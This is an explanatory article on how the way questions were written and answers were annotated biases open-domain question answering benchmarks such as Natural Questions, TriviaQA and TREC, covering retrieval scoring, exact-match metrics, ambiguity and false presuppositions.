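# How question writing and search-assisted answer annotation bias open-domain question answering benchmarks

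## What are open-domain question answering benchmarks, and how are they scored?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question from a large body of text, such as English Wikipedia, without being told which passage contains the answer. A benchmark for the task is a fixed collection of questions, each with one or more reference answers, the strings that count as correct. A system's score is the share of questions on which its output matches a reference answer. The most prominent collections are Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Two smaller ones, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC, often appear alongside them. The task is older than all five and goes back to the yearly competitions of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). CuratedTREC takes its questions from the 1999 to 2002 competitions.

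Reading comprehension is a narrower task, in which the system receives a passage with the question and has to answer from that passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, illustrate it with a paragraph on the weather and the question "what causes precipitation to fall?" In the paragraph, precipitation falls "under gravity", so the system must find that sentence, treat "under" as marking a cause, and return "gravity". Without the paragraph, the same question becomes open-domain, and the system must search for a relevant text before reading it. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, withheld SQuAD's paragraphs and had their system, DrQA, search some five million Wikipedia articles for the answers. The search made the task much harder for systems of that period. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval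 for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cite a fall in accuracy on SQuAD from above 80% to below 40%.

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019), whose analysis of collection bias later work keeps returning to, defines the task as taking a question string as input and producing an answer string as output. The system's designer chooses the source of evidence, so a language model that answers only from knowledge stored in its parameters qualifies. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on Natural Questions that applied the same rule, though every top entry searched a stored collection of some kind.

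### One question, from input to score

Most systems in this literature have two parts. A retriever picks a few candidate passages from the collection, and a reader takes the answer from them. The work is split this way because a neural reader is far too slow to go through every possible answer in the collection. Lee and colleagues cut Wikipedia into just over 13 million passages, each with more than 2,000 stretches of words that could be an answer, which makes more than 26 billion candidates per question.

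One of their questions is "what is the new orleans saints symbol called", with the reference answer "fleur-de-lis". The retriever assigns every passage $p$ a score $S_{retr}(p,q)$ for the question $q$, and the system keeps the top five. The reader then assigns a score $S_{read}(p,s,q)$ to every short span of words $s$ inside those five. The output is the text of the span with the highest sum:

$$a^* = \text{TEXT}\Big(\arg\max_{p,\,s}\ \big[S_{retr}(p,q) + S_{read}(p,s,q)\big]\Big)$$

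Lee and colleagues show how two systems with the same kind of reader but different retrievers answered this question. The system that ranked passages by shared words found a passage that contained "New Orleans Saints" and "symbol" but had nothing to do with the team's emblem, and it answered "SkyDome", the name of a stadium. The system that ranked passages by learned vectors found a sentence about the team's "logo" and answered "fleur-de-lis". The first answer scores 0 and the second scores 1. The benchmark score is the average of these scores over the whole test set.

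Researchers also score the retriever by itself. Top-$k$ retrieval accuracy is the fraction of questions for which at least one of the first $k$ passages contains the answer, which in practice means the answer *string*. An evidence passage must also support the answer, and a passage can contain the string without doing so. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of districts in Alabama, whose answer is "seven". A passage that lists Alabama among seven states with a certain food tax contains the string but is useless as evidence.

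### BM25 and dense retrieval

BM25 is the standard formula for ranking passages by the words they share with a question. Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others developed the probabilistic theory behind it in the 1970s and 1980s. In a common form it reads

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\ \log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\ \cdot\ \frac{f_{t,p}}{f_{t,p}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

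The sum runs over the words $t$ of the question. The collection has $N$ passages, of which $n_t$ contain $t$. The word $t$ occurs $f_{t,p}$ times in passage $p$, which has length $|p|$, and the average passage length is $L$. The engineer sets the constants $k_1$ and $b$.

The first factor gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 13 million passages, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a weight of about 9.5, and one that occurs in a million has a weight of about 2.5 (using natural logarithms). The second factor makes each additional occurrence of a word in a passage add less to the score. With $k_1 = 0.9$, the value Karpukhin and colleagues chose, and a passage of average length, one occurrence contributes 0.53 of the word's weight, two contribute 0.69 and ten contribute 0.92. The constant $b$, which they set to 0.4, controls how strongly the formula discounts long passages. Published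 versions of the formula differ slightly, and some differences, such as an extra factor of $k_1+1$, don't affect the ranking.

A question word adds nothing to a passage's BM25 score if the passage doesn't contain that word, even if it contains a synonym. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that names the actor who played "the villain Sauron". The words "bad" and "guy" add nothing to that passage's score. The reverse effect matters more for benchmarks, because anyone who writes a question using a passage's own words raises that passage's score, even unintentionally.

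Dense retrieval dispenses with shared words. One neural network, $E_Q$, turns the question into a vector, a second one, $E_P$, turns each passage into a vector, and the score is their inner product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results):

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

Because the passage vector does not depend on the question, engineers can compute all the passage vectors in advance, 21 million of them in Karpukhin and colleagues' case, and compare only the question's vector against the stored ones when a query arrives. Training consists of showing the networks a question, a passage $p^+$ that answers it and $n$ passages $p_j^-$ that do not, and adjusting both networks to make this quantity small:

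$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

After training, a dense retriever can place "bad guy" and "villain" close together, but it loses detail. Lee and colleagues, who represented each passage with 128 numbers, report that their dense system gave the 2007 date of an earlier book when asked about *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down*, which came out in 2016. The system got the date right when it used BM25 instead.

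Unlike BM25, which learns nothing from the benchmark beyond the values of two constants, a dense retriever usually trains on the benchmark's own training questions. Any peculiarity in how people wrote those questions therefore affects it both in training and in the test.

### Exact match

The usual score is exact match. It compares the system's answer $\hat a$ with every string in the set $A$ of reference answers and takes the best result, as in the formula that *LitSeg* (2026) gives:

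$$\text{EM}(\hat a,A)=\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\text{norm}(\hat a)=\text{norm}(a)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two strings are identical after clean-up and 0 otherwise. The clean-up, a convention that goes back to SQuAD and is described in *Rank4Gen* (2026), converts everything to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduces runs of spaces to one.

In the football question, the clean-up turns the reference "fleur-de-lis" into "fleurdelis". The answer "The Fleur-de-Lis" passes, but "A gold fleur-de-lis" fails because of the extra word "gold", and "fleur de lis" fails because the clean-up removes hyphens but keeps spaces. The clean-up can also make different answers match. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of nutrition questions in Indonesian, inherited the deletion of English articles, so its exact match score treats "vitamin" and "vitamin A" as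 the same answer. A companion measure, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words.

Exact match can penalize a more complete answer when a question has several right answers. One question in the open form of Natural Questions is "names of the metropolitan municipalities in south africa", and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for nq_open* shows seven reference answers for it, one per municipality. Under the formula above, a system that outputs one full name earns the whole point, while a system that outputs all seven in one string earns nothing, because no reference equals the combined string. Papers can also compute "exact match" differently. Most take the maximum over the references, but *Rank4Gen* takes the average, which would give the single name a seventh of a point.

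Exact matching is still widely used. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% use exact matching at least in part and 40.7% use it alone. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) uses it to score TriviaQA answers, with no language model as judge. *SAGE-QA* (2026) uses both exact matching and a model-based judge for a later version of SQuAD.

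### How five datasets became open-domain benchmarks

Not all of the five datasets began as open-domain benchmarks. Lee and colleagues followed DrQA in converting them to a common form, in which each item contains only one question string and a set of reference answer strings.

Natural Questions changed the most. Each item in the original dataset, which Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues describe in *Natural Questions*, has four parts: a query that people typed into Google, a Wikipedia page, a long answer (usually a paragraph from that page) and a short answer within the long one. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the page is the actor's biography, the long answer is a paragraph on his looks and talents, and the short answer is "jet-black". The open version, NQ-open, keeps only the question and the short answer.

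Lee and colleagues also discarded every question without a short answer and every answer longer than five tokens (roughly, words), reasoning that longer answers tend to be snippets of text with no canonical form. This step removes most questions that call for an explanation. For example, NQ-open excludes "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r" because the annotator marked a paragraph but no short answer.

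The filter keeps 87,925 of the 307,373 original training questions, or 29%. The test questions come from the original development set, because the original test set is secret, and the filter keeps 3,610 of those 7,830 questions, or 46%. The second share is probably higher because five annotators worked on each development question and only one on each training question, so there were more chances to get a usable short answer. Lee and colleagues call the 3,610 questions the "test" set, Hugging Face calls them the "validation" set, and Min and colleagues, whose competition had a newer, hidden test set, call them the "development" set.

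The other conversions were simpler. The answers in WebQuestions were entries in Freebase, a database of facts about named things, and Lee and colleagues kept only the names. They dropped the documents that came with the questions in TriviaQA and the paragraphs that came with those in SQuAD. CuratedTREC already consisted of questions and answers. The table gives the resulting size of each set and one of its questions, with square brackets marking words left out.

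| Dataset | Training | Development | Test | Example question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ-open) | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 | What does the zip in zip code stand for? | Zone Improvement Plan |
| WebQuestions | 3,417 | 361 | 2,032 | What airport is closer to downtown Houston? | William P. Hobby Airport |
| CuratedTREC | 1,353 | 133 | 694 | What metal has the highest melting point? | Tungsten |
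| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 8,837 | 11,313 | What did L. Frank Baum, […] call his home in Hollywood? | Ozcot |
| SQuAD | 78,713 | 8,886 | 10,570 | Other than […], what other AAA Auto Club chose to simplify the divide? | California State Automobile Association |

The words missing from the TriviaQA question identify Baum as the author of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Only the discarded paragraph could show which divide the SQuAD question is about.

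Larger test sets can distinguish systems whose scores are closer together. At 95% confidence, an accuracy near 30% has a sampling margin of about ±3.4 percentage points on CuratedTREC's 694 test questions and about ±1.5 points on NQ-open's 3,610. Few papers in the wider field report such margins. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

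### Three properties of the data

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences among the example questions to what the question writer knew. They classify each dataset by three properties.

| Dataset | Writer knows the answer | Writer knows the evidence | Answer found with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | no | no | yes |
| WebQuestions | no | no | yes |
| CuratedTREC | no | no | yes |
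| TriviaQA | yes | no | no |
| SQuAD | yes | yes | no |

The first three datasets consist of information-seeking questions, which are asked by people who want an answer they don't have. Someone else then has to find the answer, and at this scale they use a search engine or another program. Lee and colleagues expect this tool-assisted annotation to introduce "a moderate bias" towards whatever the tool returns. TriviaQA and SQuAD consist of knowledge-testing questions, whose writers already had the answer in mind. No tool is needed to find it, but the questions end up containing hints. SQuAD's writers also had the passage in front of them, which increases lexical overlap, the share of a question's content words that also occur in the evidence passage. Lee and colleagues call the biases of these two datasets "arguably more problematic" than the bias from tools.

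Every row of the table has at least one "yes". The two main routes also exclude each other, because a writer who doesn't know the answer makes a separate search necessary, while a writer who knows it is no longer asking for information. The table does not show how large the biases are. Lee and colleagues did not measure how far a tool skews the recorded answers or how many hints a typical trivia question contains, and their ranking of the biases by seriousness is a judgement.

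They describe everything on the list as "simply properties of the datasets rather than actionable criticisms", because collection on this scale needs such methods and they see no affordable way to gather a truly unbiased set. That is fair to the people who built the datasets, but a bias distorts the scores just as much when nobody could have avoided it.

### What validity means for a score

Validity here means that a score supports the conclusion drawn from it about answering real users. Bean and colleagues use the wider term "construct validity" for the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question, and reserve "ecological validity" for a test's relevance to real-world settings. They break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric, and a claim based on the result. For NQ-open, the phenomenon is answering people's factual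 questions, the task is 3,610 old Google queries with short answers, and the metric is exact match, which compares strings. Anyone who concludes from the score that "this system serves users well" must assume that the queries resemble what users ask, that the annotators recorded every right answer and no wrong ones, and that exact match counts right answers as correct.

A test can be sound for one purpose and misleading for another. In their example, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's result is poor evidence about its arithmetic with large numbers. Similarly, trivia questions were written for quiz players, so a high score on TriviaQA is good evidence of skill at trivia. A separate argument is needed to show that the score is also evidence about answering people who type vague queries into a search box, and such arguments are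 often missing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

A bias that raises or lowers two systems' scores by the same amount distorts each score but not their ranking, so the benchmark can still show which system is better. Lexical overlap between questions and passages is unlikely to affect all systems equally, because BM25 relies entirely on shared words and a dense retriever does not.

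## What do questions look like when the asker does not know the answer?

TREC produced the first large comparison between questions written for a test and questions from people who wanted to know something. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs TREC, added a question answering contest in 1999 as part of TREC-8. Of the 200 questions, participants and NIST staff contributed 127, NIST's assessors (who judge the systems' answers) wrote 49 from the documents, and 24 came from the log of a working system. NIST's *TREC-8 QA Data* (2002) identifies that system as FAQFinder and includes a file of the answers that question writers submitted with their questions. Most of these writers therefore already had an answer when they submitted a question.

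For TREC-9, a year after TREC-8, NIST took questions from the logs of Encarta, Microsoft's encyclopedia, and Excite, a search engine. *The TREC Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2001) reports that the best systems answered about 70% of the questions at TREC-8 and about 65% at TREC-9. Ellen Voorhees, who organised the contest, judged the second task considerably harder because it "used actual users' questions". The five-point fall probably understates the difference, since systems had improved in the meantime and only one entry, Falcon from Southern Methodist University, reached 65%. The next best systems answered about 42%, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2000).

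Only 37% of the 500 "actual users' questions" were in a user's own words. NIST's *Source of Questions* records that the logs did not contain enough well-formed questions to fill a test. 186 questions came word for word from Encarta users, and the other 314 started from "seeds" in the Excite log, where a user supplied the idea and someone else wrote the question. NIST's *QA Questions* explains that assessors then reworded 54 of the 500 in several ways, which added 193 variants. For example, "Who was Jane Goodall?" also appears as "What is Jane Goodall famous for?" Nobody consulted the documents while writing the questions, but assessors checked afterwards that the documents contained an answer.

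Even so, NIST's *Source of Questions* describes the new questions as "much more ambiguous" than the earlier set, with examples such as "Who is Colin Powell?" and "What is the best-selling book?" It contrasts the first with "Who invented the paper clip?", which can be answered with a name. Powell's name is already in the question, so the asker must want something else (a job, a biography, a reason for being in the news), but the question doesn't specify which. The best-selling book depends on the country and the year.

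### Were users' questions the reason TREC-9 was harder?

Besides the new source of questions, NIST's *Changes from TREC-8 Track* lists a larger test set, a larger document collection and a new rule that the document returned with an answer must support it. A larger test set makes scores more precise without making them lower, but the other two changes could have lowered scores by themselves.

The effect of the support rule is easy to isolate, because NIST scored every TREC-9 entry both with the rule ("strict") and without it ("lenient"). *Question Answering using a large NLP System*, by David Elworthy of Microsoft Research, reports one system's mean reciprocal rank, the contest's official measure, on both years' questions. A system could give five ranked answers to a question and earned 1 if the first was correct, 1/2 if the second was the first correct one, 1/3 for the third, and so on.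 With answers of up to 250 characters, Elworthy's system averaged 0.425 on the TREC-8 questions. On TREC-9 it averaged 0.264 under strict scoring and 0.274 under lenient scoring, so the support rule explains 0.010 of the 0.161 drop.

The larger collection is harder to rule out. Diekema, Liu and colleagues (2000), in *Question Answering*, measured their own system at each stage on TREC-9's 978,952 documents. It retrieved at least one relevant document for 625 of the 693 questions and found a paragraph with a possible correct answer for 578, but it picked out the right answer for only 243, so most of the loss came after the search. The search success was also similar to what Elworthy had seen on the smaller TREC-8 collection, where the top 100 documents contained an answer for 92% of questions. Diekema and colleagues' system retrieved a relevant document for 93% of the questions known to have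 one, though it used a different search system and about 200 documents per question.

A bigger collection could still do damage later on by offering more wrong answers to choose from. If it did, scores should have fallen for every kind of question. Elworthy's breakdown shows that they didn't:

| Kind of question | Example | TREC-8 score (questions) | TREC-9 lenient score (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
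| Who is … | Who is Desmond Tutu? | 0.55 (28) | 0.30 (52) |
| What is … | What is the population of the Bahamas? | 0.52 (39) | 0.20 (211) |
| Where … | | 0.44 (21) | 0.37 (71) |
| How many … | How many dogs pull a sled in the Iditarod? | 0.28 (15) | 0.29 (26) |
| Who did … | Who invented the paper clip? | 0.29 (20) | 0.36 (62) |
| When … | | 0.38 (18) | 0.45 (47) |

The groups are small, especially for TREC-8. Questions that ask for a date, a number or the person who did something were no harder in the larger collection. Performance fell most on "who is" and "what is" questions. Elworthy attributed the drop on "who is" questions to a kind that was absent from TREC-8. All the TREC-8 questions of this type described a person and asked for the name ("Who is the richest person in the world?"), while many of the new ones gave the name and asked for a description.

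This supports Voorhees's explanation and also narrows it. Developers had built and tuned their systems on TREC-8 questions, so some of the fall is the usual result of testing on unfamiliar material. Kenneth Litkowski of CL Research, for instance, had improved a system until it scored 0.803 on TREC-8 with sentence-length answers, but it then scored 0.296 on TREC-9. Users' questions were hard in 2000 partly because they were vague and partly because they were of kinds that people who write test questions had not thought to include. A team from the University of Montreal, whose abstract also appears in the proceedings, singled out "brief, definition-based questions of the kind most likely to be posed by users".

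### Why an unseen answer changes the question

*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of how not knowing the answer affects the wording of a question. The benchmark has 204,000 question-answer pairs in 11 languages. Its question writers saw only the first 100 characters of an article and asked something that those characters did not answer. Clark and colleagues expect this to have two effects.

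Questions can be underspecified when the asker does not know the answer. Their example is "What is sugar made from?", which could be a request for a chemical formula or for the plants that sugar comes from. Somebody who had just read about sugar cane and sugar beet would have asked which plants it comes from. To rule out the other reading, the asker has to know that it exists, which is often part of what they are trying to find out. Telling people to write more clearly would not help much, because they are not being careless.

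A writer who has not seen the answer text also isn't primed to reuse its words or grammatical constructions. One Russian question in TyDi QA asks how far Uranus is from Earth, while the passage with the answer gives "the distance between Uranus and Earth". The word "far" has no counterpart in the passage. Russian nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so even the planets' names differ between the question and the passage, and a program that looks for identical strings would miss both names.

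Clark and colleagues measured the second effect by counting the words that each question shares with the 200 characters around its answer. They compared TyDi QA with two multilingual benchmarks in the style of SQuAD. One of them, XQuAD, consists of SQuAD questions and passages and their translations into ten languages.

| Shared words per question | Russian | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.52 |
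| MLQA | – | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| TyDi QA | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The English column is the cleanest comparison because XQuAD's English questions were not translated. Translators for the other languages could see both the question and the passage, which could have added shared words. In English, questions from writers who could see the passage shared four times as many words with the text around the answer as questions from writers who hadn't seen it. Some of this gap may come from question length, because the figures are counts and a short question has fewer words to share. TyDi QA's English questions average 7.1 words.

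Clark and colleagues also point to the leaderboards of 2020. Systems had mostly solved the datasets whose question writers saw the answer, such as SQuAD, but not those whose writers didn't, such as Natural Questions. This evidence is weaker because the original Natural Questions task also gave systems an entire Wikipedia page and required them to recognise when it held no answer, which could itself have kept scores down.

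### What Google's queries went through to become Natural Questions

Natural Questions has the strongest claim of the five benchmarks to represent people who want an answer, because its questions are queries that they typed into Google. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not draw a random sample of those queries, however. A query had to have at least eight words, and several users had to have issued it within a short period. It also had to match at least one of five patterns:

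1. It starts with "who", "when" or "where", followed by a form of "do" or a verb such as "can", or by a form of "be" or "have" with another verb later on ("where does the nature conservancy get its funding").
2. It starts with "who" followed directly by a verb other than "be" ("who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s").
3. It contains several named things as well as an adjective, adverb, verb or determiner (a word such as "the").
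4. It contains a phrase for a category of things, next to a preposition or a relative clause.
5. It ends with a phrase for a category of things and has no preposition or relative clause.

The patterns separate questions from other queries, and they are fairly loose. They accept "american comedian on have i got news for you", which is a question in intent but not in form. Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked by hand and found that the patterns accepted most questions of eight words or more, except those starting with "how to".

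Next, they ran each surviving query through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results. An annotator then read the question without the page and rejected it if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible, a request for an opinion, or not clearly a request for facts, or if it clearly presupposed something false. Annotators looked for an answer on the page only after this check, and they found a suitable passage for 49% of all examples.

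The eight-word minimum probably changes the character of the questions most. It would have kept the two standard examples of a vague question, "Who is Colin Powell?" (four words) and "What is sugar made from?" (five), out of Natural Questions, along with an English TyDi QA question of average length. The search queries in one collection assembled to study clarification averaged 2.6 words. Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose long queries as a more demanding test of language understanding, and they suggest that later collections include shorter ones. But a long query has room for details that narrow down what the user wants, so the rule favours people who were already fairly specific.

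Requiring each question to come from several users favours popular subjects, and requiring a Wikipedia page favours subjects that an encyclopedia covers and that Google's ranking could find at the time. The name "Natural Questions" accurately describes the wording of the questions, which nobody edited, but not how they were selected.

### WebQuestions and CuratedTREC

The questions in WebQuestions are a step further removed from what users typed. According to *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025), its makers took questions from the Google Suggest API, which proposes completions as somebody types, and paired them with answers that crowdworkers found in Freebase. Suggested completions reflect what many people ask, so they leave out most rare or oddly phrased questions. Requiring an answer in Freebase also excludes most questions about why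 something happened.

CuratedTREC mixes questions from several sources. Lee and colleagues group it with Natural Questions and WebQuestions as a dataset whose question writers did not know the answers, which is right for the questions taken straight from search logs. But CuratedTREC draws on the 1999 to 2002 competitions, which include TREC-8, where writers submitted answers with their questions, and TREC-9, where 314 questions were worded by someone other than the user. Together with the questions from TREC-8 assessors, these two groups could account for as many as 490 of CuratedTREC's 2,180 questions (22%), even without counting the reworded variants. A high score on CuratedTREC is therefore weaker evidence of how well a system answers real users' questions than the classification suggests.

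### How much ambiguity remains

The annotators of Natural Questions were supposed to reject ambiguous questions, but many got through. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions from NQ-open. When workers found more than one answer, they also rewrote the question once for each, changing as little as possible, so that each version had a single answer. For the development and test questions, two workers did this independently and a third reviewed the results.

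They recorded more than one answer for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. The share among training questions was 47%, presumably because only one worker searched for answers to each of those. Min and colleagues sorted 100 development questions by the source of the ambiguity, with some questions counting under several headings:

| Source of ambiguity | Share | Question | Possible answers |
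|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | What season does meredith and derek get married in grey's anatomy? | 5 (informally), 7 (legally) |
| Which property | 27% | How many episode in seven deadly sins season 2? | 25, or 26 with a special episode |
| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.), 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| What kind of answer | 16% | Who sings the song what a beautiful name it is? | Hillsong Live (group), Brooke Ligertwood (lead singer) |
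| What time | 13% | When does the new family guy season come out? | a different date for each season |
| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was british pm and viceroy during quit india movement? | Winston Churchill, Victor Hope |

These examples closely fit the argument from TyDi QA. Somebody who knew that two American football players are called Clay Matthews would have said which one. The screening failed because annotators judged each Natural Questions query by its text alone, and nothing in the text of the Matthews question looks wrong. Min and colleagues trained a neural network to detect ambiguity from the question alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common label.

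*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes "surface-detectable" ambiguity, which is visible in a query's wording, from "knowledge-dependent" ambiguity, which involves several incompatible interpretations. The Natural Questions screening could remove questions with the first kind but was unlikely to catch those with the second.

"Over half" probably overstates how often a user's intention is truly unclear. Workers were told to find every plausible answer, and some of the answers they found are pedantic. For a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, they recorded both 4 November 2001, the London premiere, and 16 November, when it reached cinemas. Most people who ask want the second date. Min and colleagues looked at 15 questions that had several reference answers and for which their system gave only one of them. In four cases the system's answer was arguably the most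 likely one, and in the other eleven they found it hard to prefer any answer over the rest. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a minority of the ambiguous questions have an obvious reading.

The figure also includes questions with several compatible answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* does not count a question as ambiguous if it has one interpretation and all its answers can be true together, as with the NQ-open question about South Africa's metropolitan municipalities. "Where was snow white and the huntsman filmed?" has three answers in AmbigQA's data: the United Kingdom, Marloes Sands Beach and Gateholm island. The beach and the island are both in Wales, so the answers do not conflict and differ mainly in detail. Whether or not a question is ambiguous by this definition, if it has several good answers, a benchmark that accepts only those its annotators wrote down can mark a correct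 answer wrong.

### Questions that assume something false

People who don't know a subject also make wrong assumptions about it. "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" has no direct answer, because power plants do not store current, and a helpful reply would correct the assumption. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators read each question and its most upvoted reply, and judged whether the reply corrected an assumption in the question. It did so for about a quarter of the questions.

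By the same definition, Yu and colleagues put the share in Natural Questions below 5%, and they think its aggressive filtering is the likely reason. That is plausible, because annotators were told to reject clear false presuppositions, but filtering may not explain the whole gap. The forum attracts "how" and "why" questions about science and technology, which leave more room for misunderstanding than a question about the date of a film. The forum's figure also depends on what counts as false. Another team found 10% there, and Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to their own inclusion of questions whose assumptions were only partly wrong.

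Other faulty questions passed Google's screening, but annotators found no answer to them. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 questions from the Natural Questions development set that start with a question word and for which all five annotators had found no answer. In 30 of them, the linked Wikipedia page did not support an assumption in the question. One was "what is the stock symbol for mars candy", but Mars isn't publicly traded, so it has no stock symbol. Questions with a question word make up about 69% of the development set, from which Kim and colleagues estimate that such assumptions explain roughly 21% of all its unanswerable questions. This is compatible with the figure of under 5%, which covers all of Natural Questions and counts only assumptions that are false in the world, because Kim and colleagues counted any assumption that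 the linked page failed to confirm.

NQ-open excludes these unanswerable questions because it keeps only questions with a short answer. The omission matters to users. When Kim and colleagues showed five raters alternative replies to 100 questions with false assumptions, the raters preferred replies that pointed out the false assumption to replies that only called the question unanswerable. A system's score on NQ-open doesn't depend on whether it points out false assumptions or accepts them.

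### Whose questions these are

These questions come from a narrow group of people, first users of Encarta and Excite around 2000 and later people who typed long English queries into Google about things that Wikipedia covers. Nobody recorded who they were. Kraft and colleagues reviewed 30 popular question answering and reading comprehension benchmarks and found that all but one were in English only. The exception was XQuAD, whose non-English questions are translated from English. Most of the papers gave too little information about the people who created the data, especially the annotators, and an analysis of 20 of the datasets found skews by gender, religion and geography in the people and places that the questions mention. Translated English questions cannot replace questions asked in other languages, because people elsewhere are curious about different things. One Bengali question in TyDi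 QA asks what sapodilla tastes like, and a collection of English questions is unlikely to mention that fruit.

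## What hints enter a question when its writer knows the answer?

A quiz writer starts with an answer and looks for a question that leads to it. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* entirely from such questions, collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites where enthusiasts had written them for other people to answer. They dropped questions of fewer than four tokens, most of which they found too simple or too vague. This left 110,495 question-answer pairs, which the open-domain version of the benchmark is based on. Questions in the 95,956 pairs with usable evidence documents average 14 words, about twice the length of TyDi QA's English questions.

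Joshi and colleagues examined 200 of the questions by hand. On average a question mentioned 1.77 entities, meaning particular people, places, works or other things. They also counted several kinds of detail:

| Detail in the question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-grained type of answer | 73.5% | What fragrant essential oil is obtained from Damask Rose? |
| Only a coarse type, such as a person | 15.5% | Who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009? |
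| A time frame | 34% | What was photographed for the first time in October 1959? |
| A comparison | 9% | What is the appropriate name of the largest type of frog? |

Each detail in a question makes the answer easier to find. Asking for a "fragrant essential oil" rules out every date, place and person in a passage about roses, which leaves the reader few phrases to choose from. A year or a name gives the retriever a rare word to look for.

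People who don't know the answer also supply such details, so these percentages do not measure the bias. The Google query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" names both an entity and a fine-grained type of answer, and "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s" gives a time frame. Joshi and colleagues did not make the same count for information-seeking questions, so there is no baseline to subtract from their percentages. Detail that the question does not need is a better sign that its writer knew the answer. One TriviaQA question asks for the genre of Callan Pinckney's fitness system, and mentions that she was American, that the system carried her name, and that it sold as books and videos from the 1980s to the 2000s. Someone who had just come across the word "Callanetics" would probably ask what it is.

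### Three clues where one is enough

Joshi and colleagues discuss a question whose answer is Brigham Young. It contains three clues:

| Clue | Words it adds | Passages it points to |
|---|---|---|
| "became president of the Mormons in 1844" | president, Mormons, 1844 | leaders of the Mormon church |
| "organised settlement of the Mormons in Utah 1847" | organised, settlement, Utah, 1847 | the migration to Utah |
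| "founded Salt Lake City" | founded, Salt, Lake, City | the history of the city |

Joshi and colleagues point out that the last clue is enough by itself. Someone who wanted to know the answer would ask "who founded salt lake city", and probably wouldn't know both dates without also knowing the name.

The other two clues let a retriever find the answer in more passages. If the passage on the city's history uses "established" instead of "founded", a passage on the migration can still supply Young's name. The clues also help push irrelevant passages down the ranking, as the BM25 formula shows. Suppose "founded" occurs in 500,000 of 13 million passages, and "Mormons" and "1847" in 10,000 each (illustrative round numbers). One passage describes the founding of the city and contains each of these words once. Another describes the city's airport and contains "Salt Lake City" but none of the three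 words. Both passages have average length, and $k_1$ is 0.9 as before.

For the five-word question, the founding passage leads by 1.7 points, all from the word "founded". An airport passage could close that gap by using "Salt Lake City" twice. In the full question, "Mormons" and "1847" add 3.8 points each, widening the lead to about 9 points, and repeating the city's name could hardly close that gap.

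Extra clues also protect against mistakes in the question. Young led most of the Mormons from 1844, after Joseph Smith died, but formally became president of the church only in December 1847. The first clue is therefore imprecise at best, but a system can still answer correctly from the other two.

A dense retriever also benefits from extra clues, but it has to fit them all into a fixed-length vector. Lee and colleagues say this is why their 128-dimensional vectors could not match BM25 on questions whose writers knew the answer.

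### Independent of the passage, but not of the answer

TriviaQA's writers wrote their questions before anyone had chosen the evidence passages. Joshi and colleagues argue that this separation "allows us to control for potential bias in question style or content". But Lee and colleagues put TriviaQA among the datasets with the more troubling biases, because its questions contain hints "that would not be present in naturally occurring questions".

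Both can be right, because a passage supplies wording, as the comparison of XQuAD with TyDi QA suggests, while knowing the answer supplies facts. A writer who has never seen the evidence passage on Brigham Young still knows about 1847 and Utah, and can put both into the question. Keeping the passage away from the writer therefore limits copied wording but not added facts.

Joshi and colleagues have some evidence for their view. They compared 100 questions with the Wikipedia sentences that answered them and found a different grammatical structure in 69%. The main link between question and sentence was a synonym in 41%, and a separate category, covering 17%, also required outside knowledge. At least 42% of the questions fell into neither category, and these presumably used much the same words as their evidence.

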